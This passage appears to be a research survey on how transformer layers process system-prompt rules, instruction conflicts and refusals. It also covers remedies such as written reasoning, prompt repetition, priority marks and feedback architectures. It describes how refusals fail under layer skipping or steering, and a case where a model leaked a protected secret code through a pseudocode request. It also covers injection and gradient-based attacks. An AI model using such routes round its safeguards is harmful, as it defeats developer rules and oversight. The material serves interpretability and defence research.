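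A small change also isn't necessarily a late one, because penetration counts layers regardless of their position. In the 80-layer Qwen-2.5-72B, safety rules had a penetration of 5.1%, or about four layers, which could be anywhere in the stack. The claim that they are near the output relies mainly on an argument about training. Companies train models to refuse by scoring the final answer, which might concentrate the learning in the last layers.

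Usama and Chang also located each model's integration point, where similarity falls most steeply from one layer to the next. It came in the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, the Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 models and most Qwen models. A late integration point doesn't necessarily mean that the instruction arrived late, because similarity may already have fallen in earlier layers. In OLMo-2-7B, 22 of the 32 layers were below the threshold on average, so about 20 layers had already changed before the steepest fall. The top layers also convert the answer into a particular word, so similarity is likely to drop there whenever a prompt changes that word.

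The probe results are evidence against the simplest version of late arrival, in which nothing about the rule is available until the upper layers. They are consistent with the model encoding the instruction but not acting on it. However, the probe may have recognised the prompts by their wording. There were only 19 prompts, each paired with 100 queries, so ordinary cross-validation would put the same prompts in both the training and test data. As with forbidden words, a probe can detect the wording long before the model forms the complete rule. Testing the probe on prompts excluded from its training data would show whether it detects more than vocabulary.

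### When system and user want opposite things

Conflicting instructions are a better test, because the model can't satisfy both. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions about format, wording or style, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain English. They put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. Across eight models, the share of cases in which the model followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. When the user's message contained a task but no competing instruction, every model followed the system prompt at least 94% of the time.

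That last figure is informative about timing because the user's message can't change the vectors of the system prompt that precedes it. If those vectors form early enough to produce JSON when nothing opposes the instruction, they form just as early when the user asks for plain English. The model could still be late to recognize that the two instructions conflict, or that the system's has priority. An unopposed instruction may also succeed from a layer that would be too late for an opposed one.

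Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a control in which both instructions appeared in the user's message. Compared with this control, placing an instruction in the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often and Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often. Llama's result looks more like a learned preference for the user's message than the effect of a delay.

At layer 26 of 32, a probe on Llama's residual stream at the last token of the prompt predicted with 97% accuracy whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. A classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached 80%. The probe predicts "user" when Llama is about to follow the user, so its accuracy doesn't show that Llama represents the system prompt's priority and then disregards it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues say that a model capable of both outcomes must encode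 the difference somewhere.

Their steering experiment adds causal evidence. They trained one probe for each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' directions, and added the result to the residual stream at layer 12 while Llama generated its answer. Among intelligible responses, system compliance rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. Llama's answer could therefore still be changed at layer 12, and the 20 layers above could carry out the system's instruction once steered toward it.

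The evidence covers one model and four formatting conflicts, and steering had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. Some answers were wrongly counted as successes because the automatic checker accepted the future tense as present tense. Steering along another direction, which separated the outcomes better than any other at that layer, raised compliance only to 15.6%. To find a layer after which instructions come too late to shape the answer, a researcher would have to apply the same steering at successive layers and see where it stops working.

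*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) had studied the same Llama model with 120,000 prompts about language, length and keywords. The accuracy of probes predicting which instruction the model would follow rose quickly through the lower layers and levelled off near layer 10, before most of the deadlines measured in models of this size. But Zeng did not include a baseline given only the type of conflict, and the results from Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that such a baseline would also have predicted well.

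Zeng also calculated how much the attention paid to each instruction directly raised or lowered the score of the first output token. In 26% of conflicts between system and user, the two instructions pushed that score in opposite directions, and the system's instruction prevailed in only 11% of those cases. In other prompts, the user's message contained both instructions and attributed one of them to a majority of professionals. These instructions pushed in opposite directions less often, in 16% of conflicts, but the majority's instruction prevailed in 72% of those cases. The model can apparently resolve such conflicts in favour of one side within a single pass, and it responds more to a claim of consensus than to the system role. However, the first token is a crude indicator, since one can seldom tell from it how many sentences will follow.

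Zeng tried to transfer this deference to the system prompt by steering at layer 12. Answers to a test question became shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity, so the steering didn't restore the system's priority.

One more result counts against a simple delay. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, inserted extra attention blocks that read only the system prompt into a 28-layer Qwen model, left the original weights unchanged, and compared ten placements. Blocks in the later layers generally worked better than early or densely packed ones. If the upper layers ran too late to use a rule, extra access there shouldn't help. The best placement varied by task, however, and Li trained each version only once. The new blocks may also write to the answer in ways that the original layers can't. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen late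 placement scored 58.6% on a test of system-prompt compliance. A control with the same number of added parameters scored 42.3%, but the unmodified model scored 60.8%. (Other designs mark each token's priority in every layer instead of adding a separate route.)

### Recognising harm and refusing

How models handle formatting conflicts may be a poor guide to how they handle safety rules. Researchers have studied refusals in more detail, but mostly refusals that companies train into a model's weights, which don't depend on a written rule in the prompt. These studies can show how many layers separate recognising a harmful request from refusing it.

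A model usually detects a harmful request in earlier layers than those that determine whether it refuses. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some layers to save time. By layer 16 of 32, a probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 harmful requests, 62 registered as harmful at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. For a few requests, refusal depended on whether the model ran one particular later layer.

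*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) reports a similar gap in Ouro, the looped model family that Mu and Wang studied. Harmfulness was nearly as readable after the first loop as after the last, but reliable refusal depended on the later loops. Safety training at randomly chosen depths made the model better at separating harmful from harmless requests after a single loop, so training can move some of this computation earlier.

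In both studies, the model detects in time that a request is harmful but sometimes fails to refuse it. These failures appear when the model runs less of its computation than usual, so the steps that should turn detection into a refusal are missing. Neither study shows information arriving too late in an ordinary transformer.

In complete models, the middle layers seem to matter most for whether the model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that changing internal features associated with refusing harmful requests in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B had almost no effect at layer 9 and the clearest effect at layer 20. At layer 31, the change also altered the wording, from first-person refusals to warnings about the request. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal align most closely near layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28.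 Neither result is consistent with a filter that operates only near the output, although a system-prompt rule could work differently from trained refusal.

The closest thing to a critical window for refusal is in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reran harmful requests that the model had answered, adding the direction for "harmful" to the residual stream as it wrote each token. The model refused 93% of them when the direction was added at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They conclude that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. The actual cutoff may be less sharp than this decline, because the added vector had the same length at every layer and was therefore relatively weaker in later ones.

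The push also had to continue across tokens. When Kompella and Mahajan applied it at layer 10 in a single pass, it raised the refusal word's score at that layer, but the increase was gone by the output. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the refusal seems to build up over that text. A signal that comes too late to affect one token may therefore still influence later ones.

The last layer also contributes. Its feed-forward part pushes strongly toward refusal, and its attention pushes almost as strongly against it. Halving the attention's contribution made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with little loss of fluency. Some of Sarvam's failures therefore seem to happen because a late layer overrides the refusal, or because the refusal signal is slightly too weak, rather than because the rule arrived too late.

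A refusal can also fail because the decision to refuse uses only part of the information the model has computed. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) locates this decision at the last control token before the reply. Swapping internal representations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 showed that refusal depends mainly on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgments draw on much more. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals seemed to draw on broader moral content, so this isn't a general rule. If it holds for some models, their trained refusals would be little help in enforcing a business rule such as "don't discuss unreleased products", because breaking that rule doesn't cause the kind of harm the model has learned to refuse.

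### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's representation of a safety rule in the system prompt forms in layers too late to affect its answer to a query the rule covers. The tools for this experiment exist, and it would need three parts.

The first is a set of rules that matter to the query. For example, the system prompt of a pharmacy's assistant might forbid recommending doses, and a user might ask how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. Most models would answer without the rule, so a refusal must come from the rule and not from safety training. Each query should also appear with an unrelated rule of the same length, and each rule with a query it doesn't cover. The researcher would then analyse the cases where the model follows the rule separately from those where it breaks it.

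The second part would measure when the model reads the rule. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) supplies a suitable method, which blocks attention to the instructions from a chosen layer $u$ upward. For a later token $i$ and a rule token $j$, the attention score in layer $l$ becomes

$$\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}+m_l,\qquad m_l=\begin{cases}0 & l<u\\ -\infty & l\ge u\end{cases}$$

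where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors and $d$ is their number of dimensions. With $u=1$, later tokens can't read the rule at all. As $u$ rises, compliance should rise with it and then level off, and the layer where it levels off marks the end of the critical window.

If safety rules are late-stage filters, blocking only the upper layers should make the model break rules it had been following. If the model fails to follow a rule because the rule arrives too late, blocking those layers should not change the failure. Each generated token can read the rule again, as Sarvam's gradual refusals illustrate, so the researcher should block only the prompt's tokens in one condition and both the prompt's and the generated tokens in another, and score the start of the answer separately from the whole.

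In cases where the model breaks the rule, the third part would make the rule available at an earlier layer. The researcher would copy the rule's vectors from a layer above the end of the window to one well below it and hold them fixed, choosing both layers on a separate set of prompts. The controls would use an unrelated rule and random vectors. Another condition would leave the rule's vectors in place and strengthen attention to them within the window. If stronger attention restores compliance as often as copying the vectors does, the rule was probably too weak rather than too late.

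To test whether the model computes too late that a question about ibuprofen falls under the ban on doses, the researcher would have to copy the vectors of the question's own tokens, not the rule's, from later layers to earlier ones. These vectors might already carry a general tendency to refuse, so the control should use vectors from a question that a different rule forbids. If those repair the answer just as often, the patch has transferred a refusal rather than the application of this particular rule.

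Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B would be good models to start with, since their integration points are at opposite ends of the stack. If that difference reflects when a model can use its system prompt, moving the rule earlier should help Gemma more. The samples must be large because the controlled gains from back-patching on two-step questions were small and unstable. With repair rates near 50%, reliably detecting a ten-point difference between two independent groups takes roughly 400 failures in each.

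## Giving the model more tokens, or marking priority in every layer

A processor can stall until a missing value is ready. A transformer's closest equivalent is to process more tokens before it answers. Each new token passes through every layer and can attend to everything before it. Developers can add tokens by asking for written reasoning, inserting filler or repeating the prompt. They can also move a rule before the text it governs. None of these changes adds a connection from late layers to early ones.

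### What an extra token can read

Extra tokens, like any others, can read a result only above the layer where it formed. If a rule's meaning forms at layer 24, a token ten thousand places later can first read it at layer 25, just like the next token. The model can get around this limit only by writing the result out as tokens.

In the fishing example, suppose "bank" takes on the river sense in a layer too late for the question's tokens to use it. If the model first writes "he is by a river", the tokens that follow can use "river" from the first layer. Filler tokens wouldn't help this way, because their lower layers attend to the same ambiguous "bank". Repeating the sentence produces a second "bank", which can also attend to the words that followed the first one. This could settle its meaning sooner but isn't guaranteed to.

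| Remedy | What it could repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A result that forms too high in the network, if the model writes it down | Vectors of earlier tokens, which stay as they were |
| Filler or pause tokens | Too much work for too few tokens | A result needed below the layer where it forms |
| Repeating the prompt | Tokens that come before the information they need | A result needed below the layer where it forms |
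| Putting the rule first | Material whose tokens couldn't attend to the rule | The rule's own tokens, which can't attend to the material |

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Written reasoning is the only one of these remedies that can feed a result from the late layers back into the first layer. But the model may already have its answer before it starts to write. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with an instruction to think step by step, and kept the 258 it answered correctly. They searched every layer at every token before the first word of reasoning, and counted the answer as readable if a lens ranked it first anywhere. For comparison, they searched for a plausible wrong answer in the same way.

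| Type of question | Answer readable, logit lens | Answer readable, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving one fact | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial deduction and tracking | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering objects from clues | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

In most of the retrieval questions, the model had already found the answer before it wrote out the steps, so reasoning probably helps little there. In the ordering puzzles, the answer became readable only as the model wrote its last steps. Multi-hop questions fall in between. By analogy, a written step might help more with a rule such as "never mention our largest competitor", where the model has to identify the competitor as Acme, than with a rule that names Acme.

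Reasoning can still be useful when the answer appears early. For the three types of question where answers were often readable, the answers typically appeared around layers 24 to 26 of 34. These layers are above those where later tokens stop reading a country's name in simple questions about capitals. Writing the answer down makes it available to layers that had already run before it appeared. Zahedi and colleagues didn't edit the early answers, so it is unknown whether the model used them.

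Refusals show a similar pattern. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A probe on the last layer at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance), while the word at that token predicted almost nothing.

To see whether later reasoning changes the outcome, Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning text off at various points and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, then

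$$4q(1-q)$$

is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2. A model that refused 6% or 94% of the time would give about that value, while a coin flip would give 0.875. Switching reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. No model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at accepting harmless ones.

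The probe reads the top of the network, so it can't show whether the decision formed early or late in that first pass, but the later text seldom changed it. This is discouraging for deliberative alignment, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes as training a model to identify the relevant safety policies and reason over them before responding. Ri and colleagues found that existing training methods of this kind mostly make models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. But they studied harmful requests and trained refusals, and more may depend on the reasoning when the instruction is a business rule in a system prompt.

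### Reasoning about conflicting instructions

Reasoning does help when system and user instructions conflict. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the conflicts in IHEval. One version of the prompt added a hint to think about how the two instructions relate, and stated that the system prompt takes precedence. They also trained each model, with the hint, on 7,192 examples, half with a conflict. The table shows how often the models handled conflicts correctly.

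| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 32% | 34% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 35% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43% | 71% | 91% | 93% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 17% | 20% | 20% | 38% |

Late arrival could explain the gains from reasoning, but so could weak suppression, because restating the rule puts a copy of it close to the answer. The hint added another 20 points in the largest Qwen model, which suggests that this model often failed to apply the right priority even when it could reason. Qwen3-8B reached 45% when Zheng and colleagues trained and tested it with the hint but no reasoning, so some conflicts need no extra tokens. Forcing the trained model to reason longer brought no significant gain.

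Reasoning didn't always make the models safer. Without safety rules in the system prompt, it made disguised harmful requests succeed more often in all five models, for example raising the rate from 78% to 87% in Qwen3-8B. On a test of prompt injection, in which text in the input is meant to override the developer's instructions, reasoning made attacks succeed less often in all five.

A model can also state the rule correctly in its reasoning and then break it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) sorts failures by the first step that went wrong in the reasoning text: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which one takes priority, or carrying out that decision. In one example, the system prompt contained a secret code and told the model not to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the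 reply must not contain the secret code, then included it in the pseudocode.

Late arrival can't easily explain that failure, because the rule had entered the network again as plain words before the model began its answer. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety conflicts were of this kind. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's safety failures came mainly from choosing the wrong instruction.

Checking a finished draft goes further than reasoning beforehand because the model can read its own violation as text. Kariyappa and Suh had models review each draft and rewrite it if it broke a higher-priority instruction. This cut violations of formatting and wording rules by 81% to 99% in three models, but it raised median response time by 48% on requests with no conflict. The method worked less well on safety rules in Claude Sonnet 4.6, partly because the check accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

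Reasoning also leaves the vectors of earlier tokens unchanged, which may be why it didn't reliably close the gap between named and pictured subjects.

### Filler and pause tokens

Filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, give the model more passes without adding useful text. Pause tokens are a trained version. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes them as learnable tokens that delay the answer until the model has processed the last one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common tests. Newer models often benefit from it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions.

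Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 when the models had to answer at once, with filler between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. DeepSeek gained only three points when the task was to add two recalled facts, such as two atomic numbers. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected from the causal mask.

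With the logit lens, Brauer and colleagues found the first recalled number mainly at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the top layers just before the answer. To check that the model uses what is stored at the filler tokens, they took problems that involved one recalled fact and replaced the keys and values at those tokens with those from another problem. The other problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave it 13% of the time.

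On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in the same layer order as in a single pass without filler. Filler therefore seems to spread the usual computation over more tokens without making it deeper. Two lookups that would otherwise compete at one token can happen at separate tokens, which may make each step more reliable. But if a bridge entity forms above the layers that hold the second fact, those layers still can't use it. When DeepSeek failed to add two facts despite the filler, both numbers were readable but their sum wasn't.

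### Repeating the prompt

In a repeated prompt, every token of the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested prompt repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025). When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it, at a lenient threshold of $p<0.1$. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length did not improve accuracy.

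The gains from repetition were larger when the answer options came before the question, because the first copy of each option can't attend to the question but the second copy can. The largest reported gain was on a test that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. The model reads the list before it learns which name to look for, so repetition plausibly fixes a problem caused by the order of the text, which would not require any result to reach a lower layer.

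When models reasoned step by step, repeating the request helped significantly in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the request. Repetition and reasoning may therefore help in partly the same way.

Repetition doesn't help every model or every task. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that ten copies of an arithmetic problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 47% to 60%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 showed no measurable gain. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading and factual questions. This may be because the accompanying passage appeared only once, or because the models or tasks differed from those where repetition helped.

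Another limit is that a full repeat doubles the memory the prompt occupies and roughly quadruples the attention computation while the model reads it. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced this overhead by repeating only the 15% of tokens that a small added network scored as hardest to predict. On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy over seven tests was 66.9% without repetition, 68.5% with a full repeat and 68.3% with the partial one. This method might not repeat a rule made of common words.

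Repeating a system-prompt rule after the user's message would let the copy's tokens attend to the request, which the original's tokens can't do, so they could represent how the rule applies to it. None of these experiments tested that, and an improvement would be hard to interpret because repetition also makes the rule more prominent. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a large gain from prominence alone. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, increasing attention to a system prompt that demanded French raised the share of fully French outputs from 31% to 94%. This added no layers or tokens, so the rule had been too weak. In a larger Qwen model, extra attention also made the output discuss the instruction itself more often.

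### Where to put the rule

The order of a rule and the text it governs matters for the same reason as the order of a drug warning and a photograph. If "ignore any instructions in the following email" comes first, the model has a chance to process the email differently from the start. But the model must represent the rule in an early enough layer for the email's tokens to use it.

An early rule can also lose influence as more text follows it. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to respond only in English, inserted unrelated exchanges, and then had the user ask for a French version of the previous answer. The model kept to English 62% of the time after one unrelated exchange, but never after eight. Yet when they asked the model whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it almost always answered correctly.

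The added exchanges came after the rule, so they couldn't change the rule's vectors or delay their formation. The model probably paid less attention to the rule, though the longer conversation could also have delayed its recognition of the conflict at the request's tokens. A fixed reminder after the conflicting message sharply reduced violations of formatting and wording rules, but it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less compliant on safety conflicts. A developer might put a rule before the material it governs and repeat it afterward, then check whether both copies help.

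### A priority mark at every layer

Some conflicts might be easier to resolve if the model didn't have to work out where each piece of text came from. One method puts special delimiter tokens around instructions and data. Another, called instructional segment embedding, adds a trained vector to every input token to mark its priority level. Both methods supply this information only at the input, before the first layer.

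Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add such a vector at every layer. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector of token $i$ entering layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's priority level, the layer receives

$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i].$$

$S_j$ is a small table with one trained vector for each priority level, and every layer has its own table. The model also adds a vector after the last layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so three levels require

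$$(32+1)\times 3\times 4096 = 405{,}504$$

extra parameters, about 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to ignore instructions hidden in data, using each kind of mark. Simple handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against any of them. Marks at every layer made a clearer difference against attacks that used the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, cutting their success rate by a factor of about 1.4 to 9 compared with the better of the two input-level methods. The quality of ordinary answers mostly stayed about the same, and the largest reported loss was in Llama-3.1-8B under one training method.

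An input-level mark is present before the first layer, so these results don't show that it arrives too late. The mark may fade as the residual stream grows, or a layer may remove it. Giving each layer its own table also lets training fit the mark to that layer's format. Work with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the mark's strength matters. The model's internal vectors are unusually large, and the defence worked poorly until Kariyappa and Suh increased the initial size of the marks fivefold. Adding the same vector at every layer would help separate the benefit of repeating the mark from that of fitting it to each layer.

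The experiments also provide little evidence about conflicts between system and user instructions, because both shared the top priority level. The other two levels were for data and the model's own responses. The method allows separate levels for system and user, but these tests didn't use them.

Even with separate levels, the mark identifies only the source of a token. In a given layer, every token of the system prompt receives the same vector, whether the sentence is "never mention our largest competitor" or "always mention our largest competitor". The mark could help an early layer recognise that a sentence has priority, but the model must still work out that the competitor is Acme and that the rule forbids its name. If it does so at layer 24 and the layers that would use this information end at layer 20, the mark doesn't make the information available in an earlier layer.

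## Sending late-layer results back to early layers

A priority mark gives every layer the source of a token, but it can't carry a late layer's results back to early layers. In an ordinary transformer, only a newly generated token can do that. Several groups have therefore built models with a direct route from late layers to early ones, much like forwarding in a processor. *Turbo Connection* (Tang and Lu, 2026) presents its design as a way to build back-patching into the model, so that nobody has to copy vectors by hand.

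### Running out of layers

Mozer and colleagues give a general argument for such a route. Suppose a model has to keep track of something that changes as it reads, such as who holds which box. Let $s_t$ be the state of affairs after token $t$, and let each new token $x_t$ update it:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Token $t$ can read $s_{t-1}$ only in a layer above the one that produced it, so each new state forms at least one layer higher than the last. After 32 updates, a 32-layer model has no layers left. Well before that, the lower layers can no longer read the state. Mozer and colleagues see the question about an ATM at the river bank as a case of this with just two steps.

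Written reasoning avoids the limit, but Mozer and colleagues consider it wasteful for inferences that people make without noticing, such as whether "bank" in a sentence means a riverbank or a financial institution.

They also describe a guessing game in which a user asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100. The model answered that its number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. A version that reasons in writing chose 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. A shortage of layers is a doubtful explanation for these inconsistencies, because the game had lasted only two or three turns and, in the second case, the number was already in the text.

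Mozer and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this argument. A transformer can often combine updates in groups. For example, it can determine whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones by combining neighbouring digits in one layer and neighbouring pairs in the next, so $n$ digits need only about $\log_2 n$ layers. It can also look back at the text instead of carrying a state forward. Recurrent networks in the 1990s had trouble retaining one bit from the start of a long sequence, but a transformer can attend to that bit directly.

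A fixed rule in a system prompt is more like that bit than like a changing state, because its words remain available and interpreting them takes the same number of layers however long the conversation gets. The argument applies better to a rule that later messages keep switching on and off.

### What each design sends down

The Feedback Transformer introduced this kind of connection in 2020. As Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it, the model uses learned weights to mix the outputs of all layers for each token, and every layer can attend to the mixtures from earlier tokens. Even the first layer can then use what the top layer computed for any earlier token. But the model has to process its training text one token at a time, which makes it hard to scale up.

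Later designs differ in what they send and where it goes. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) runs a model once, lets a low layer attend to the higher layers' vectors from that run, and then runs the model again. Tang and Lu connect several upper layers to several lower layers of the next token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the whole top-layer vector with the next token's input. LIFT, the design in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026), instead sends back the model's probabilities for the next word. In Xiong and colleagues' own design, Attention Latent Feedback, each attention or feed-forward module weighs many outputs from the previous token.

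| Design | What it sends | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | A mixture of each token's layer outputs | All layers | Every layer of all later tokens |
| Back attention | A mixture of vectors from the tokens so far | Layer 6 and above, in the pretrained models | Layer 6, in a second run over the same text |
| Turbo Connection | Several vectors, each through its own linear map | Several upper layers | Several lower layers of the next token |
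| Full-bandwidth Transformer | One complete vector | The top layer | The next token's input |
| LIFT | Probabilities of the 1,024 likeliest next tokens | The output | The next token's input |
| Attention Latent Feedback | A mixture of module outputs, and the final vector | The reader's own height and above | Every module of the next token, and its input |

The top layer isn't necessarily the best one to feed back. Xiong and colleagues fed back one layer at a time in models with 8 and 10 layers, and layers 7 and 8 worked best. The final vector is mainly used to predict the next word, which the model receives as input at the next position anyway.

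*The Temporal Residual* (Cai, Zhu and Arora, 2026) added a second residual stream to a 32-layer model. This stream continues from one token to the next. Every module can read it and write to it, and training determines how much each one does. After training, modules near layer 16 wrote to it most, and those from layer 20 upward wrote very little. A rule whose meaning formed at layer 24 would therefore barely enter this stream, unless training on such rules changed the weights.

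On ordinary text, Attention Latent Feedback helps mainly by giving the model results a layer or two earlier. Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned mixture with a plain average of four outputs: the one at the reading module's own depth and those of the next three modules, which together span about two layers. This kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in prediction error. The result is little evidence about whether feedback would help with a rule that forms ten layers too late.

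### Following a rule through the equation

*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) gives the simplest form of feedback:

$$u_t = e_t + W\,\mathrm{rms}(h_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is the ordinary input vector of token $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the top layer's output vector for the previous token, "rms" rescales $h_{t-1}$ to a standard size, and $W$ is a learned matrix. Layer 1 receives the sum $u_t$ instead of $e_t$.

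Take the rule "never mention our largest competitor" again, in a 32-layer model that identifies Acme in layer 24, at the last word of the rule, although the layers that choose a name end at layer 20. Without feedback, that is too late. With feedback, the result can take another route:

1. The information stays in the residual stream at the rule's last word and reaches the top layer.
2. The matrix $W$ passes it into the input of the next token, which might be a marker that ends the system prompt.
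3. All later tokens, including those of the user's question, can read it there from layer 1.

Any of these steps can fail. A higher layer might erase the information, $W$ might not pass it on, or the layers up to 20 might not have learned to use it. LIFT sends back only the probabilities for the next word, and after the end of a rule these may contain little information about Acme.

### Training without waiting for every token

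An ordinary transformer can train on all the tokens of a text at once, because the text is known in advance and each layer needs only the results of the layer below. With feedback, token $t$ can't enter layer 1 until token $t-1$ has left the top layer, so a text of 8,192 tokens would require 8,192 runs in sequence.

Tang and Lu shorten the wait by processing tokens in groups. With groups of $g$ tokens, each token receives feedback from the token $g$ positions earlier, and a text of $k$ tokens takes $k/g$ steps. The longest chain of layers also becomes shorter by a factor of $g$.

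Three of the other designs (the Full-bandwidth Transformer, Attention Latent Feedback and the temporal residual) approximate the feedback by running over the whole text several times. The first pass has no feedback. In each later pass, a token receives the vector that the previous token had at the end of the pass before. With the simple equation above, pass $p+1$ uses

$$u_t^{(p+1)} = e_t + W\,\mathrm{rms}\big(h_{t-1}^{(p)}\big).$$

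The model can process all tokens in a pass simultaneously, and two or three passes usually come close to the result of processing them one by one. To limit the computation, Wang and colleagues trained their largest models with a single pass for the first 75% of training. The later passes raised total computation by 28% to 50%.

A model trained this way may behave differently when it generates text. One of Wang and colleagues' models, trained with at most two passes, became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed this in a model trained on 200 billion tokens, but a model trained on 400 billion needed more of these batches. Cai and colleagues compared eight training recipes. The model with the lowest prediction error in the usual measurement was no more accurate than an ordinary model when it wrote out solutions.

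Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates, was also unstable. When Cai and colleagues scored those answers with parallel passes, accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Reusing the vectors saved during generation prevented this.

For most of its training, LIFT avoids repeated passes by getting its feedback from an existing language model, which reads each training text first and supplies the probabilities. LIFT also learns to predict these probabilities, and it switches to its own predictions for the last tenth of training. Recirculation, which Mozer and others proposed in August 2026, needs no training. As *Write Back the Δ* (2026) explains, it adds a rescaled copy of a deep layer's vector to a lower layer of an already trained model.

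### Results and costs

| Design | Model size (parameters) | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back attention | 3 to 8 billion | Two-step questions: from 7–12% correct to 37–48% | A second run of the model |
| Turbo Connection | 1 to 8 billion | Odd or even number of ones: from 54% to 100% in one model | Training and prompt reading become partly sequential |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | 1 billion | School mathematics: 73%, against 68% for a standard model | 50% more training computation; generation about 2% slower |
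| LIFT | 135 million to 1 billion | Better than standard models trained on the same amount of text | An extra model during training; 3% more parameters in the largest model |
| Temporal residual | 4.2 billion | Competition mathematics: 5 to 13 points higher | About 2.9 times the training cost per token; generation at 66–86% of normal speed |
| Attention Latent Feedback | 1.6 to 4 billion | Average of 17 tasks: 47.0%, against 45.1% | 25% more training computation; 1.1% more per generated token |

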